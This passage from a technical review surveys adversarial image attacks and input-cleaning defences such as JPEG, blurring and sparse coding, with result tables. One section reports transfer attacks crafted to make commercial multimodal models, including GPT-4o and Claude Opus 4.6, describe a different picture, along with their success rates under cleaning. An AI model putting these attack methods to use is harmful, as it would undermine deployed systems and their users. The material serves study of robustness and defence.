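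A strong blur worked far better, keeping accuracy at 69.72% under the same attack and lowering it by four points on clean images. Rounding each colour channel to three levels, spreading the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels (Floyd-Steinberg dithering) and then blurring kept accuracy at 79.55%, with the same loss on clean images. Belousov and colleagues also tested attackers who allowed for the dithering, and report that the defence still worked in the worst case. Simple cleaning can thus stop attacks that get past JPEG, provided that it removes more of the image. But even this blur does little to remove broad patterns. Its kernel is 9 pixels wide with a standard deviation of 3, which leaves stripes that repeat every 8 pixels with 10% of their strength and stripes that repeat every 40 pixels with 94%.

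Attackers of commercial models that describe images can prepare in a similar way. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) craft images on open models, aiming to make the target describe a different picture. They vary exposure and colour balance as they do so, which is meant to help the perturbation work on models the attacker has never seen. Cleaning only partly stopped another attack on such models, in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026). Gaussian noise lowered the success rate to 68% on both GPT-4o and GPT-5, and a median filter lowered it to 78% on GPT-4o and 64% on GPT-5. JPEG made little difference, which suggests that the attack does not depend only on the high frequencies that JPEG suppresses.

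## The case that low-frequency attacks pass through

Guo, Frank and Weinberger argue that a perturbation built only from low frequencies should survive cleaning, because the cleaning step has to keep the photograph's own low frequencies. They also give a reason to prefer low frequencies when there is no defence. Networks learn from photographs whose content lies mostly in the low frequencies, so they probably react more strongly to changes there. If so, an attacker who guesses at random will succeed more often with low-frequency perturbations than with pixel noise.

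### Why random search gains from slow waves

To draw low-frequency noise, the attacker works backwards from the DCT:

1. Pick a ratio $\rho$ and draw a random number for each of the $\rho d \times \rho d$ lowest-frequency coefficients of each colour channel.
2. Set all the other coefficients to zero.
3. Apply the inverse DCT to turn the coefficients into pixel changes.

At $\rho = 1/8$, the attacker draws 2,352 numbers instead of 150,528, which is 64 times fewer. The shortest remaining wave repeats about every 16 pixels, twice the width of a JPEG block.

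Guo, Frank and Weinberger first added such noise to 1,000 ImageNet photographs without any search, and counted how often a ResNet-50 changed its label. At equal L2 size, noise with $\rho$ around 1/8 worked best and ordinary pixel noise ($\rho = 1$) worked worst. They then gave the attacker the gradient and ran the Carlini-Wagner attack inside the same bands:

| Ratio $\rho$ | Free coefficients | Success rate (%) | Average MSE |
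|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150,528 | 100.0 | 0.000028 |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 100.0 | 0.000069 |
| 1/16 | 588 | 95.5 | 0.000161 |
| 1/32 | 147 | 56.0 | 0.000156 |

The restriction puts a white-box attacker at a disadvantage. At $\rho = 1/8$ every attack still succeeds, but the average MSE is 2.5 times as large as without it.

The two results are consistent. Let $g$ be the gradient of the margin over all $k$ values, and $g_L$ the part of it that lies in the $m$ low-frequency coefficients. A white-box attacker follows the steepest slope, which is $\|g\|_2$ in the full space and $\|g_L\|_2$ in the low band, so the restriction can never make it steeper. A random direction of length 1 has a typical slope of only $\|g\|_2/\sqrt{k}$ in the full space and $\|g_L\|_2/\sqrt{m}$ in the low band. Random search therefore gains from the restriction whenever the low band holds more than $m/k$, here 1/64, of the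 squared gradient. If the network were linear near the image, an MSE 2.5 times as large would mean that the band holds about 40% of the squared gradient. A random low-frequency direction would then be about five times as steep as a random pixel direction.

### Two query attacks in the low band

To adapt the boundary attack, the attacker only has to draw the noise for the sideways step from the low band. No single ratio $\rho$ suits every image. With a high $\rho$, the perturbation shrinks quickly for about 2,500 iterations and then stalls, while a low $\rho$ starts slowly but eventually gives a small perturbation. Guo, Frank and Weinberger therefore start parallel runs at 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, and drop the worse half of the runs every 500 iterations until one is left.

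The score-based attack of Ilyas and colleagues is called NES, after the natural evolution strategies it uses. Making it low-frequency only requires choosing different directions $u_i$ for the gradient estimate. For this attack, one ratio, $\rho = 1/2$, worked for all images.

| Attack on an undefended ResNet-50 | Median queries, pixel noise | Median queries, low-frequency noise |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack, untargeted | 4,020 | 1,128 |
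| NES, targeted | 22,389 | 12,444 |

The boundary attack counts as successful once the MSE falls below 0.001, and the medians cover only successful runs. For NES, the success rate within 100,000 queries also rose from 94.7% to 98.6%.

Only part of the boundary attack's fourfold reduction in queries comes from using low frequencies. Guo, Frank and Weinberger also kept the sideways step at a fixed size in the low-frequency version, which removed the second query needed to check it in each iteration. The median number of iterations fell from about 2,010 to 1,128, a factor of 1.8. NES improved by the same factor.

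The NES result also provides little evidence about whether attacks survive cleaning. At $\rho = 1/2$ the attacker uses waves that repeat as often as every four pixels, many of which JPEG would delete. Only the boundary attack was also tested against a defence.

### Against JPEG and bit-depth reduction

Guo, Frank and Weinberger placed either JPEG compression at quality 75 or a reduction to 3 bits per colour value in front of the ResNet-50. The attacker saw only whether the label was still correct and did not know which defence was in use. On 1,000 images, the pixel version of the boundary attack made no progress against either defence. The low-frequency version reduced the average MSE to about 0.001 after 30,000 queries.

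The failure of the pixel version is evidence for cleaning, since this attacker could see the output of the whole pipeline. The attack probably failed because JPEG deletes most of each sideways step. The boundary attack moves along the boundary to find a place where the wrongly labelled region comes closer to the original photograph. If cleaning removes that sideways movement, the classifier receives almost the same image as before, and the next step towards the original restores the correct label. A sideways step made of low-frequency waves does reach the classifier. A wave that repeats every 16 pixels goes through only half a cycle within an 8 × 8 block, so JPEG stores it mainly in the lowest-frequency coefficients, which it rounds most finely.

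Although bit-depth reduction is not a frequency filter, it scrambles fine patterns and preserves the local averages that make up a broad one. Suppose the attacker brightens a textured patch by 8 of the 255 steps. About 22% of the pixels cross a threshold, as in the previous section, but now all of them jump upwards by 36, so the patch still becomes 8 steps brighter on average. If the attacker instead moves each pixel up or down by 8 in a carefully chosen pattern, a random 22% of the pattern survives, at more than four times its original strength, and the rest vanishes.

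Cleaning still made the attack much harder. On the undefended network, the low-frequency boundary attack reached an average L2 size of 6.98, or an MSE of 0.00032, in an average of 2,926 queries. Against the cleaned network, the attack used ten times as many queries and still had an MSE three times as large. It also failed on some images, since an average MSE of 0.001 leaves part of the sample above the limit, and both versions of the attack failed on one of the published examples. The defences were also fairly mild. The JPEG defences in the previous section went down to quality 50, 23 and 20, and these results don't show how many queries the attack would have needed at those settings.

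But stronger low-pass cleaning would face the same difficulty. The strong blur that worked so well against the transfer attack on DINOv2 would leave a stripe pattern that repeats every 16 pixels with about two thirds of its strength, and patterns that repeat over longer distances would keep more.

### SimBA: one wave at a time

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, reduce the score-based attack to a few lines of code. Their method, SimBA, is a random search that takes its proposals from a list of mutually perpendicular patterns of length 1. If adding a pattern with a fixed step size $\epsilon$ doesn't lower the probability of the correct class, the attacker tries subtracting it, and if that fails too, moves on. No pattern comes up twice. Since the patterns are perpendicular, their squared lengths add up, and after $T$ tries the perturbation satisfies

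$$\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon\sqrt{T}.$$

In the basic version, each pattern is a single colour value of a single pixel. In SimBA-DCT, it is a cosine wave, drawn first from the lowest eighth of the frequencies and then from gradually higher ones if the attacker runs out. In single steps on a ResNet-50, either adding or subtracting the pattern lowered the probability of the correct class for 98% of the low-frequency waves, compared with 73% of the pixels.

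| ResNet-50, ImageNet | SimBA (pixels) | SimBA-DCT |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted: median queries | 944 | 582 |
| Untargeted: average L2 size | 3.98 | 3.06 |
| Targeted: median queries | 7,038 | 4,854 |
| Targeted: success rate (%) | 100 | 96.5 |

In the targeted test, using low frequencies reduces the number of queries on most images, but on a few the attack fails even after 60,000 queries. Some images seem to have no nearby adversarial example in the low-frequency band, which also explains why the white-box attack fails at very low ratios. The advantage disappears on CIFAR-10, where SimBA needed an average of 322 queries and SimBA-DCT needed 353. Guo, Gardner and colleagues attribute this to the small images, which leave much less room to reduce the dimension.

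They did not test either version on a defended model, and write that it was unknown whether existing defences would work against attackers who adapt through queries. The arithmetic suggests that cleaning would interfere with SimBA-DCT at its published step size of 0.2. A low-frequency wave with that L2 size changes no value by more than half a brightness step. If a defence rounds the image to 3 bits per value, only about 250 of the 50,176 values in the colour channel cross a rounding threshold, and each jumps by 36 brightness steps. Together these jumps have an L2 size of about 2.3, eleven times that of the wave. Rounding errors could therefore easily hide the change in score that the attacker is looking for. A larger $\epsilon$ would help, but it would also make the perturbation larger. This is less of a problem for the low-frequency boundary attack because its sideways steps are a fifth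 of the remaining distance, or 2.4 when the perturbation has an L2 size of 12.

According to the 2019 paper, Google charged $1.50 per 1,000 images. At that price, a median SimBA-DCT attack on an undefended model would have cost 87 cents, and the 30,000 queries that the boundary attack needed against JPEG would have cost $45.

### Low-frequency transfer against competition defences

Fewer dimensions make any random search easier, so the query savings alone do not prove that low frequencies are special. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) controls for this by comparing attacks that can change the same number of DCT coefficients in a 299 × 299 image, taken from the lowest frequencies, the highest, a middle band or a random selection. The attacks use the momentum iterative method (MI-FGSM), a version of I-FGSM that carries part of each gradient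 over to the next step. In the paper's most common setting, the attacker can change 128 × 128 coefficients, or 18.3% of the total.

They tested their attacks on the cleaning steps of the top four entries in the 2017 NIPS competition, in which the JPEG defence of Das and colleagues finished 16th. Each step was placed in front of the same network, an Inception-ResNet trained on adversarial examples from several models. The winning entry used a trained denoiser, the second random resizing and padding, the third a mixture of shears, shifts, zooms and rotations, and the fourth a median filter. Untargeted attacks could change each pixel value by up to 16/255, and targeted ones by up to 32/255.

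Attacks restricted to low frequencies beat those restricted to any of the other three bands in every comparison, so the smaller search space does not explain their success. In the gray-box test, they also clearly beat the unrestricted attack against the four systems that clean their input. They succeeded as often against the winning denoiser as against the undefended network, even when targeted. Untargeted attacks crafted on other networks also succeeded more often when restricted to low frequencies, but targeted ones failed to transfer with or without the restriction.

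Two of these defences move the image around instead of filtering it, and low-frequency patterns have an advantage there too. Shifting a picture by two pixels turns a stripe pattern that repeats every four pixels into its own negative, but one that repeats every 16 pixels still mostly overlaps its old position.

Sharma and colleagues found that the low-frequency attack had no advantage against NASNet, a network without adversarial training or cleaning. It did worse than the unrestricted attack with white-box access, and it did not transfer better from other ordinary networks. They conclude that adversarial training reduces a network's weaknesses mainly outside the low frequencies, perhaps because the training examples rarely contain low-frequency perturbations. All four cleaned systems used an adversarially trained classifier, so part of the attack's success against them came from a weakness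 in that classifier. The gray-box comparison still counts against cleaning, because the cleaning steps hindered the unrestricted attack far more than the low-frequency one.

The perturbations were also visible at a limit of 16/255 whenever the attacker used 128 × 128 coefficients or fewer, though a standing woman, for example, was still recognisable. The 16/255 limit permits an MSE of up to 0.0039, almost four times the threshold that Guo, Frank and Weinberger set for an imperceptible change. Their query attack against JPEG is therefore better evidence than the competition tests that faint low-frequency perturbations pass through.

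Qian, He and colleagues later compared Guo, Frank and Weinberger's low-frequency attack with ordinary PGD on defended networks, using a smaller version of ImageNet (*Appendix for LEA2*). Their own attack, LEA2, combines perturbations from several frequency regions.

| Attack success rate (%) | Adversarially trained network | JPEG, quality 75 | Total variation minimisation | Spatial smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
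| PGD | 48.87 | 49.47 | 30.39 | 42.94 |
| Low-frequency attack | 41.96 | 42.55 | 37.06 | 44.81 |
| LEA2 | 59.97 | 59.39 | 46.06 | 55.92 |

The rates under JPEG are so close to those in the first column that the cleaning steps were probably applied before an adversarially trained network here as well. If so, JPEG did nothing against any of the three attacks, and plain PGD remained stronger than the low-frequency attack. Total variation minimisation lowered PGD's rate by 18 points and the low-frequency attack's by only five. Restricting the attack to low frequencies therefore helped when the cleaning was strong enough to weaken PGD.

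JPEG compression reduced attack success more when it protected an ordinary network. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, JPEG at quality 50 cut the success rate of MI-FGSM against a ResNet-20 from 93.15% to 36.46%. LEA2's success rate fell only from 90.48% to 77.60%. Qian and colleagues found that MI-FGSM barely changes the low frequencies, while LEA2 spreads its changes over the whole spectrum.

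### Transfer attacks that vary the whole spectrum

An attacker can use the DCT to prepare for unknown models without restricting the perturbation to slow waves. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack*, start from the observation that different networks rely on different frequencies of the same image. A perturbation crafted on one network may therefore depend on waves that the target barely uses. Their spectrum simulation attack imitates a range of networks by varying the spectrum of the input. At each step, the attacker computes

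$$T(x') = \text{IDCT}\big(\text{DCT}(x' + \xi) \odot M\big),$$

where IDCT is the inverse DCT, $\xi$ is Gaussian noise and $M$ multiplies every coefficient by its own random factor between 0.5 and 1.5. The attacker averages the gradient over 20 such copies and then changes the image. All frequencies take part. Applying the DCT to the whole image worked better than applying it to small blocks, as JPEG does.

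They tested the method on nine defences, changing each pixel by at most 16/255. The baseline, TI-DIM, already adds momentum, varies the size and padding of the image, and smooths the gradient with a Gaussian kernel. The table gives untargeted success rates for images crafted on Inception-v3 alone.

| Defence | TI-DIM (%) | TI-DIM with spectrum simulation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 56.7 | 86.7 |
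| Random resizing and padding | 30.2 | 70.1 |
| Trained denoiser (the 2017 winner) | 36.0 | 77.8 |
| Neural Representation Purifier, a trained cleaning network | 22.0 | 56.0 |

Crafting the attack on four networks at once raised the figures to 95.8% against JPEG and 83.5% against the purifier. However, TI-DIM reached 87.5% against JPEG with four networks and no spectrum simulation, so a better choice of substitute networks helped about as much as the frequency method.

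A comparison by Long and colleagues separates transfer from low-pass filtering. They ran a variant that also averages over scaled copies of the image, with and without smoothing the gradient. Smoothing made almost no difference against JPEG (91.3% success with it, 91.8% without), but it raised success against the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet from 64.8% to 77.9%. This agrees with Sharma and colleagues that low-frequency perturbations exploit a weakness of adversarial training. It also shows that an attacker can get past JPEG without favouring low frequencies.

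Despite its name, the Low-Frequency Adversarial Attack does not test whether low-frequency changes alone get past defences. Wang, Shi and Wang, in *LFAA*, chose the name because the method adds a generated pattern to the low-frequency part of the image. However, the pattern contains fine texture from the target class, and the method removes much of the photograph's own texture to make room for it. The attack transfers well, with 80.1% targeted success from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, compared with 55.2% for the best rival, but that success reflects high-frequency content as much as low.

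### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The most detailed recent test targets commercial models that accept images and answer in text. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, craft an image on three open vision networks so that the target model describes a different picture of the attacker's choice. At each step they multiply the DCT coefficients of the gradient by

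$$\phi(d) = (1 - d)^{1.5},$$

where $d$ runs from 0 for the average brightness to 1 for the fastest wave. They reason that the fast part of the gradient mostly reflects quirks of the substitute networks. The pixel limit is again 16/255, and an attack succeeds if GPT-4o rates the model's description as more than 0.5 similar, on a scale from 0 to 1, to its description of the chosen picture.

| Cleaning step | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | GPT-5.4 (%) | Gemini 3 Flash (%) |
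|---|---|---|---|
| none (1,000 image pairs) | 76.8 | 44.5 | 50.8 |
| JPEG, quality 75 (100 pairs) | 80.0 | 48.0 | 55.0 |
| Centre crop, 90% (100 pairs) | 83.0 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| Gaussian blur (100 pairs) | 29.0 | 3.0 | 22.0 |

JPEG did not protect the models. The best earlier attack, M-Attack-V2, also survived it, with 70.7%, 35.0% and 45.0% on the three models. Yuan and colleagues credit their attack's lead under cleaning to lower-frequency perturbations, but it also led on all three models without cleaning.

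The blur result is harder to reconcile with that explanation. This blur is much weaker than the one in the DINOv2 test, with a standard deviation of half a pixel, and a stripe pattern that repeats every eight pixels keeps 94% of its strength. The attack's success on Claude Opus 4.6 still fell to 29%, which suggests that it depends heavily on waves only a few pixels long, because slower waves would have come through almost unharmed. The method can produce such short waves. The factor $\phi$ still passes about half of a horizontal wave that repeats every four pixels, and the attacker then moves pixels by a fixed amount according to the sign of the accumulated gradient, which brings sharp edges back.

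On undefended models, filtering with an exponent of 1.5 raised the attack's average success rate from 62.8% to 69.0%, but the stronger filter, with an exponent of 3, lowered it to 53.5%. These averages cover six models and 100 image pairs. An attacker who shifts further towards low frequencies to survive blurring would apparently lose some transferability. Yuan and colleagues did not test the stronger filters against cleaning, so the size of that trade-off is unknown.

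Other recent tests also show attacks surviving JPEG compression, but they provide less evidence about the role of frequency. *Transferable Dual-Domain Feature Importance Attack against AI-Generated Image Detector* (2025) combines gradients from the pixel and frequency domains to fool detectors of AI-generated images. After JPEG compression, blur or noise, the attack lowered a detector's accuracy more than rival attacks did in most settings, and it transferred better than versions restricted to either domain. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) bases its attack on attention patterns that different networks share. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 65.40% of images under JPEG and 45.15% under bit-depth reduction.

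*MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) supports the original argument more directly. It adds a faint perturbation to personal photographs to stop others from training deepfake generators on them, and optimises the perturbation to survive the JPEG compression that social networks apply. This goal does not specify a frequency band, yet the resulting perturbation has its energy in the low and middle frequencies, where ordinary attacks put little. It survived compression at quality 75 and 50. Its MSE is about 0.0005, half the limit that Guo, Frank and Weinberger use, so surviving JPEG does not require a change as large as those in the competition tests.

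## Attacks on wavelet coefficients and large sparse coefficients

A low-frequency attack relies on the cleaning step to keep slowly varying patterns. Compression and thresholding also keep large coefficients at fine scales, such as those from stripes and sharp edges, so an attacker can put a perturbation there too.

Hard thresholding leaves a change to a large coefficient intact, but JPEG's rounding can enlarge the change or erase it. With a table constant of 50, a coefficient of 120 rounds to 100, but adding 8 before rounding gives 128, which rounds to 150. Adding 8 to a coefficient of 100 has no effect, because 108 also rounds to 100. The attacker therefore needs luck or feedback to find changes that survive.

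### Largest coefficients and lowest frequencies

A query attack from 2021 applies this idea with the DCT. The attacker transforms the image, changes only the $k$ coefficients with the largest absolute values, and transforms it back.

The attack's designers compared the largest coefficients with the lowest frequencies on 10,000 colour images of 256 × 256 pixels. Of the 192 largest coefficients in an image, an average of 77 (40%) were not among the 192 lowest frequencies. For the 3,072 largest, the share was 32%. They then deleted part of each CIFAR-10 test image and measured how well ordinary networks classified what remained. The ResNet-50 scored 91.37% on complete images.

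| Coefficients kept | Accuracy with 50% kept (%) | Accuracy with 30% kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| largest | 90.73 | 87.59 |
| lowest frequencies | 79.30 | 73.29 |
| highest frequencies | 20.89 | 16.13 |

They conclude that the largest coefficients affect a network's decisions most. But the squared error of the rebuilt image equals the energy of the deleted coefficients, so keeping the largest ones always gives the closest copy of the original. It is no surprise that a network classifies that copy best. The test shows that networks need these coefficients to recognise the picture, but not that a small change to them is especially damaging.

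The attack tests that more directly and has two versions. In the first, the attacker adds Gaussian noise to the chosen coefficients, queries the label and tries again with new noise. The attack succeeds if the label changes while the MSE stays below 0.001. On six CIFAR-10 networks, noise on the largest coefficients needed fewer queries than noise on the same number of low frequencies. The results are given as histograms of query counts and the number of images misclassified within ten queries, so they are hard to compare with the medians for SimBA-DCT or the boundary attack.

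The second version pushes the image towards another class. The attacker collects labelled sample images, keeps the $k$ largest coefficients of each, and scales these to length 1. Let $s$ be the coefficients of the image under attack, $\hat s$ its own scaled sparse version, and $\hat u$ the most similar sparse version from a different class. The attacked coefficients are

$$\tilde s = s - a(\hat s - \hat u),$$

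where $a$ sets the strength. The change removes some of the image's own pattern and adds some of the other image's, and leaves alone whatever the two have in common. For an image with $N$ values, it has an MSE of

$$\frac{2a^2}{N}\,(1 - \hat s \cdot \hat u).$$

With an MSE of at most 0.001, this version produced misclassification rates of 13.7% to 25.6% on the six networks, compared with 13.1% to 25.3% for the low-frequency equivalent. The attack on the largest coefficients had the higher rate in all 18 comparisons, but never by more than 1.5 points, and on the ResNet-50 with $k = 20$ the difference was 0.1 points. On a classifier of ten animals, trained for the experiment with Google Cloud Vision and downloaded to run locally, random noise changed the labels of 132 out of 500 images when added to large coefficients and 129 when added to low frequencies.

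Even these small leads may partly result from how the designers defined low frequency. Their formula is a one-dimensional DCT of all the pixels laid end to end. In a 32 × 32 image, it ranks a wave that repeats every 64 pixels as the 33rd lowest of 1,024 frequencies, even though that wave repeats every two rows and so forms fine stripes. If the experiments followed the formula, the low-frequency method used for comparison was not the one that Guo, Frank and Weinberger proposed.

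The designers tested no cleaning step or other defence. Their results suggest that large coefficients are about as good a target as low frequencies on an undefended network, but only an argument supports the claim that such perturbations survive compression.

### A sparse search through wavelet coefficients

Cai, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *A Zeroth-Order Block Coordinate Descent Algorithm for Huge-Scale Black-Box Optimization*, give better evidence that large coefficients matter. Theirs is a score-based attack on wavelet coefficients. If $W$ is the wavelet transform and $\eta$ the change to the coefficients, the attacker looks for

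$$\min_{\eta}\; \ell\big(W^{-1}(Wx + \eta)\big) + \lambda \|\eta\|_0 .$$

Here $\ell$ is the Carlini-Wagner loss, a form of the margin, and the second term penalises the number of changed coefficients. The inverse transform spreads each change over a patch of the image, so the result looks more natural than a few altered pixels.

Estimating the full gradient would take a great many queries, because the transform they use produces 676,353 coefficients for each image. Their algorithm, ZO-BCD, estimates it in small parts and assumes that most of its entries are close to zero:

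1. Divide the coefficients at random into about 4,000 blocks of 170.
2. Draw 52 lists $z_1, \dots, z_{52}$ of 170 random signs, each +1 or −1. The same lists serve for every block.
3. Pick a block at random. For each list, add $\sigma z_i$ to the block, with $\sigma = 0.01$, query the model, and record the slope $y_i$, which is the change in loss divided by $\sigma$.
4. Find the list $v$ with at most ten non-zero entries whose products $z_i \cdot v$ come closest to the measured slopes. This is the estimated gradient for the block.
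5. Subtract a multiple of $v$ from the block and return to step 3.

The fourth step is sparse recovery, a standard signal-processing problem, which the attacker solves with an existing method called CoSaMP. A block of four coefficients shows how this saves queries. Suppose the true gradient is (0, 0, 3, 0), and the attacker tries the sign lists (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, −1, −1). The slopes are 3, 3 and −3. If only one coefficient matters, it must be the third, because only its signs in the three lists (+, +, −) fit these slopes. Three measurements are therefore enough to find the gradient for all four coefficients. For a block of 170 coefficients, the attacker needs 52 measurements.

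Cai and colleagues prove that the number of queries grows with the number of important coefficients and hardly at all with the total number of coefficients. The proof assumes a convex loss and a gradient with many exact zeros. Neural networks may not meet either condition, so the evidence for the attack is experimental. They attacked an Inception-v3 on 1,000 ImageNet images that it had classified correctly, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. Any wrong label counted as a success.

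| Attack | Success rate (%) | Average L2 size | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZORO (sparse recovery on pixels) | 90 | 21.1 | 2,950 |
| ZO-BCD, all wavelet coefficients | 92 | 14.1 | 2,131 |
| ZO-BCD, large wavelet coefficients only | 96 | 13.7 | 1,662 |

In the last row, the attack is restricted to coefficients above 0.05 in absolute value, about 90,000 per image. This raises the success rate by four points and cuts the number of queries by 22%. At Inception-v3's usual input size of 299 × 299 pixels, an L2 size of 13.7 corresponds to an MSE of 0.0007, below the limit of Guo, Frank and Weinberger.

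The smaller search space cannot explain much of this gain. At 52 queries per step, an average run visits only 30 to 40 blocks. Each block is a random sample of the coefficients, so shrinking the pool at random would barely change a typical block. The large coefficients must therefore have steeper slopes on average than the small ones. Frequency may partly explain this difference, since large coefficients are mostly coarse ones, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of size from that of frequency.

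It is less clear that these perturbations survive because they are placed on coefficients that were already large. The cut-off of 0.05 equals about 13 brightness levels, and a third of all coefficients pass it. JPEG with a table constant of 50 deletes everything below 25 levels, so a typical compressor would discard many of the coefficients that count as large here. However, the changes themselves are big. The attack takes about 32 steps and alters at most ten coefficients in each, or 320 in total. To reach a total L2 size of 13.7, those coefficients have to change by roughly 0.8 each, about fifteen times the cut-off. A change of that size would survive most thresholds even if the original coefficient were zero. By concentrating the perturbation, the attacker creates new large coefficients and depends less on finding existing ones.

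In a variant, Cai and colleagues deleted all the small coefficients before attacking the rest, as an attacker might do with a JPEG2000 file. The success rate rose further and the perturbation shrank, although they warn that the deletion also alters the image before the attack begins. They also tested denoising on the attacked images, which is relevant to whether the defender has to use the same transform as the attacker.

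The image results don't show how much the wavelets contribute, because ZORO differs from ZO-BCD in more than its domain. A test on one-second speech recordings isolates their effect better, since it used the same algorithm with and without wavelets. Both versions fooled the classifier almost every time. The version without wavelets needed only 894 queries, but its perturbation was louder than the recording. The wavelet version needed 3,452 queries, and its perturbation was almost 14 decibels quieter than the recording. The two versions also used different step sizes, so tuning may explain part of the contrast.

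### Sparse by frequency, and whole wavelet bands

*Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2020) presents a query attack that also uses ideas from the theory of sparse signals, but selects coefficients by frequency. Against a ResNet-50, the attacker changes only the 1,500 lowest-frequency DCT coefficients of an image with 150,528 values. In each query, the attacker raises each of these coefficients by a fixed amount, lowers it by the same amount or leaves it unchanged. The attacker keeps all the changes if the margin falls.

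The attacker also records which options have worked. Each of the three options starts with one success and one failure, a success rate of 1/2, so all three are equally likely to be chosen. If moving a coefficient up then helps, that option's rate rises to 2/3, and the attacker's next choice has a 40% chance of being that option and a 30% chance of being each of the others.

With an L2 limit of 5 and at most 2,000 queries, Li's attack succeeded on 84.8% of images and used an average of 430 queries per success. SimBA-DCT succeeded slightly more often, on 87.0%, but averaged 604 queries. On the other two networks tested, VGG-16 and Inception-v3, Li's attack succeeded more often than SimBA-DCT and used fewer queries.

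Li and colleagues also restricted the NES attack either to the low frequencies or, as a control, to a random subspace. Restricting it to the low frequencies raised its success rate on the ResNet-50 from 52.0% to 79.2%, while the rate with the random subspace was 50.7%. This agrees with Sharma and colleagues that the choice of coefficients matters, not just their number.

With a pixel limit of 16/255, Li's attack also removed the top three labels from 84% of 50 images on Google Cloud Vision, using an average of 314 queries per success. These results support low-frequency search but do not show that it gets past a defence, because Li and colleagues put no cleaning step of their own in front of any model, and it is unknown whether Google cleans its inputs.

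*WaveTransform* (Anshumaan, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) instead attacks whole wavelet bands, starting from white-box access. A one-level wavelet transform splits the image into a coarse band and three bands of horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the coefficients in the chosen bands, moves each coefficient by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, rebuilds the image, and clips the pixel changes to at most 8/255.

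Every band was vulnerable. On CIFAR-10, attacking the coarse band alone cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 94.38% to 3.11%. Attacking the three detail bands cut it to 1.03%, and attacking all four bands cut it to 0.16%. The bands are not perfectly separated, because each run starts from random noise in every pixel and the trimming spreads changes across bands. The coarse band also includes patterns that repeat every four pixels, so it is much wider than the low band in most low-frequency attacks.

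WaveTransform was weaker as a transfer attack. Images crafted on the ResNet-50 lowered a DenseNet-121's accuracy from 94.76% to about 47%, and images crafted on the DenseNet lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy to about 43%. The attack transferred best when it changed all the bands. Changing only the detail bands still lowered accuracy to about 51%, which suggests that transfer doesn't depend on low frequencies alone.

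Anshumaan and colleagues did not test JPEG or any other cleaning step, but one of their defences is similar. It smooths the filters in the network's early layers, and smoothing a first-layer filter has nearly the same effect as blurring the image before the filter acts. This defence raised accuracy under PGD by 30 points, but accuracy under WaveTransform fell slightly, from 0.16% to 0.11%. Adversarial training worked much better, leaving accuracy at 60.81% on one network and 62.73% on another.

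### Keeping only a few coefficients

Researchers on the defending side have also used sparsity, reasoning that an attacker has little room if only a few coefficients survive. The clearest form of the argument is in Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018), *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*. Their classifier computes a weighted sum $w \cdot x$ and chooses between two classes by its sign. An attacker who can change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ pushes each one in the direction of its weight, and shifts the sum by

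$$\varepsilon \|w\|_1 .$$

The defender now keeps only the $K$ largest of $N$ wavelet coefficients. If the attacker doesn't adapt, the shift shrinks to about $K/N$ of its former size. An attacker who knows about the filter can use a white-box version of the large-coefficient attack, which targets the part of $w$ that lies in the kept coefficients. This works better, but the shift still shrinks to $K/N$ of its former size, up to a factor that grows slowly with $N$.

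The task in the experiment was to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, changes of 0.25 reduced accuracy from 98.20% to zero. With 2% of the coefficients kept, accuracy fell by only about one point under the first attack and four points under the second. *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018) extends the theory to neural networks by treating them as linear near each image, and also reports experiments on MNIST.

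One of the theory's two assumptions that favour the defender is a limit on the change to each pixel, which forces the attacker to spread the perturbation thinly. Under an L2 limit, the attacker can put the entire perturbation into the coefficients the defender keeps. If the defender keeps $K$ of $N$ coefficients and the weights are random, the largest possible shift then shrinks only to $\sqrt{K/N}$ of its former size, which is 14% when the defender keeps 2% of the coefficients.

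The other assumption is that the weights are random and unrelated to which coefficients are large. This probably isn't true of networks trained on photographs. The white-box results of Guo, Frank and Weinberger implied that the lowest 1/64 of frequencies held about 40% of a ResNet-50's squared gradient. If a filter kept exactly those frequencies, an attacker with an L2 limit would retain $\sqrt{0.4}$, or 63%, of the original power, compared with 12.5% for random weights. Cai's results suggest the same for large wavelet coefficients. Digits are also much sparser than photographs, so a defender of an ImageNet classifier could not discard 98% of the coefficients with as little loss.

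Sun, Tsai and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Defense by Stratified Convolutional Sparse Coding*, built a sparse defence that handles photographs. It learns a small dictionary of 64 filters, each 8 × 8 pixels, from clean images and rebuilds every input from as few of them as it can. For one colour channel, it chooses the maps $m_i$, which say where and how strongly each filter $h_i$ appears, to minimise

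$$\tfrac12 \Big\| x - \sum_i h_i * m_i \Big\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i \|m_i\|_1 ,$$

where $*$ is convolution. The second term pushes most entries to zero, much as soft thresholding does. The dictionary is small on purpose, because extra filters tend to learn fine detail that could also reproduce a perturbation. To keep photographs recognisable, the defence sorts images into groups and learns a separate dictionary for each.

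The defence did well against attackers who ignored it. A retrained ResNet-50 scored 72.1% on clean ImageNet images and 67.8% under I-FGSM, where the undefended network scored 1.2%. Accuracy fell to 1% under a white-box attack with BPDA.

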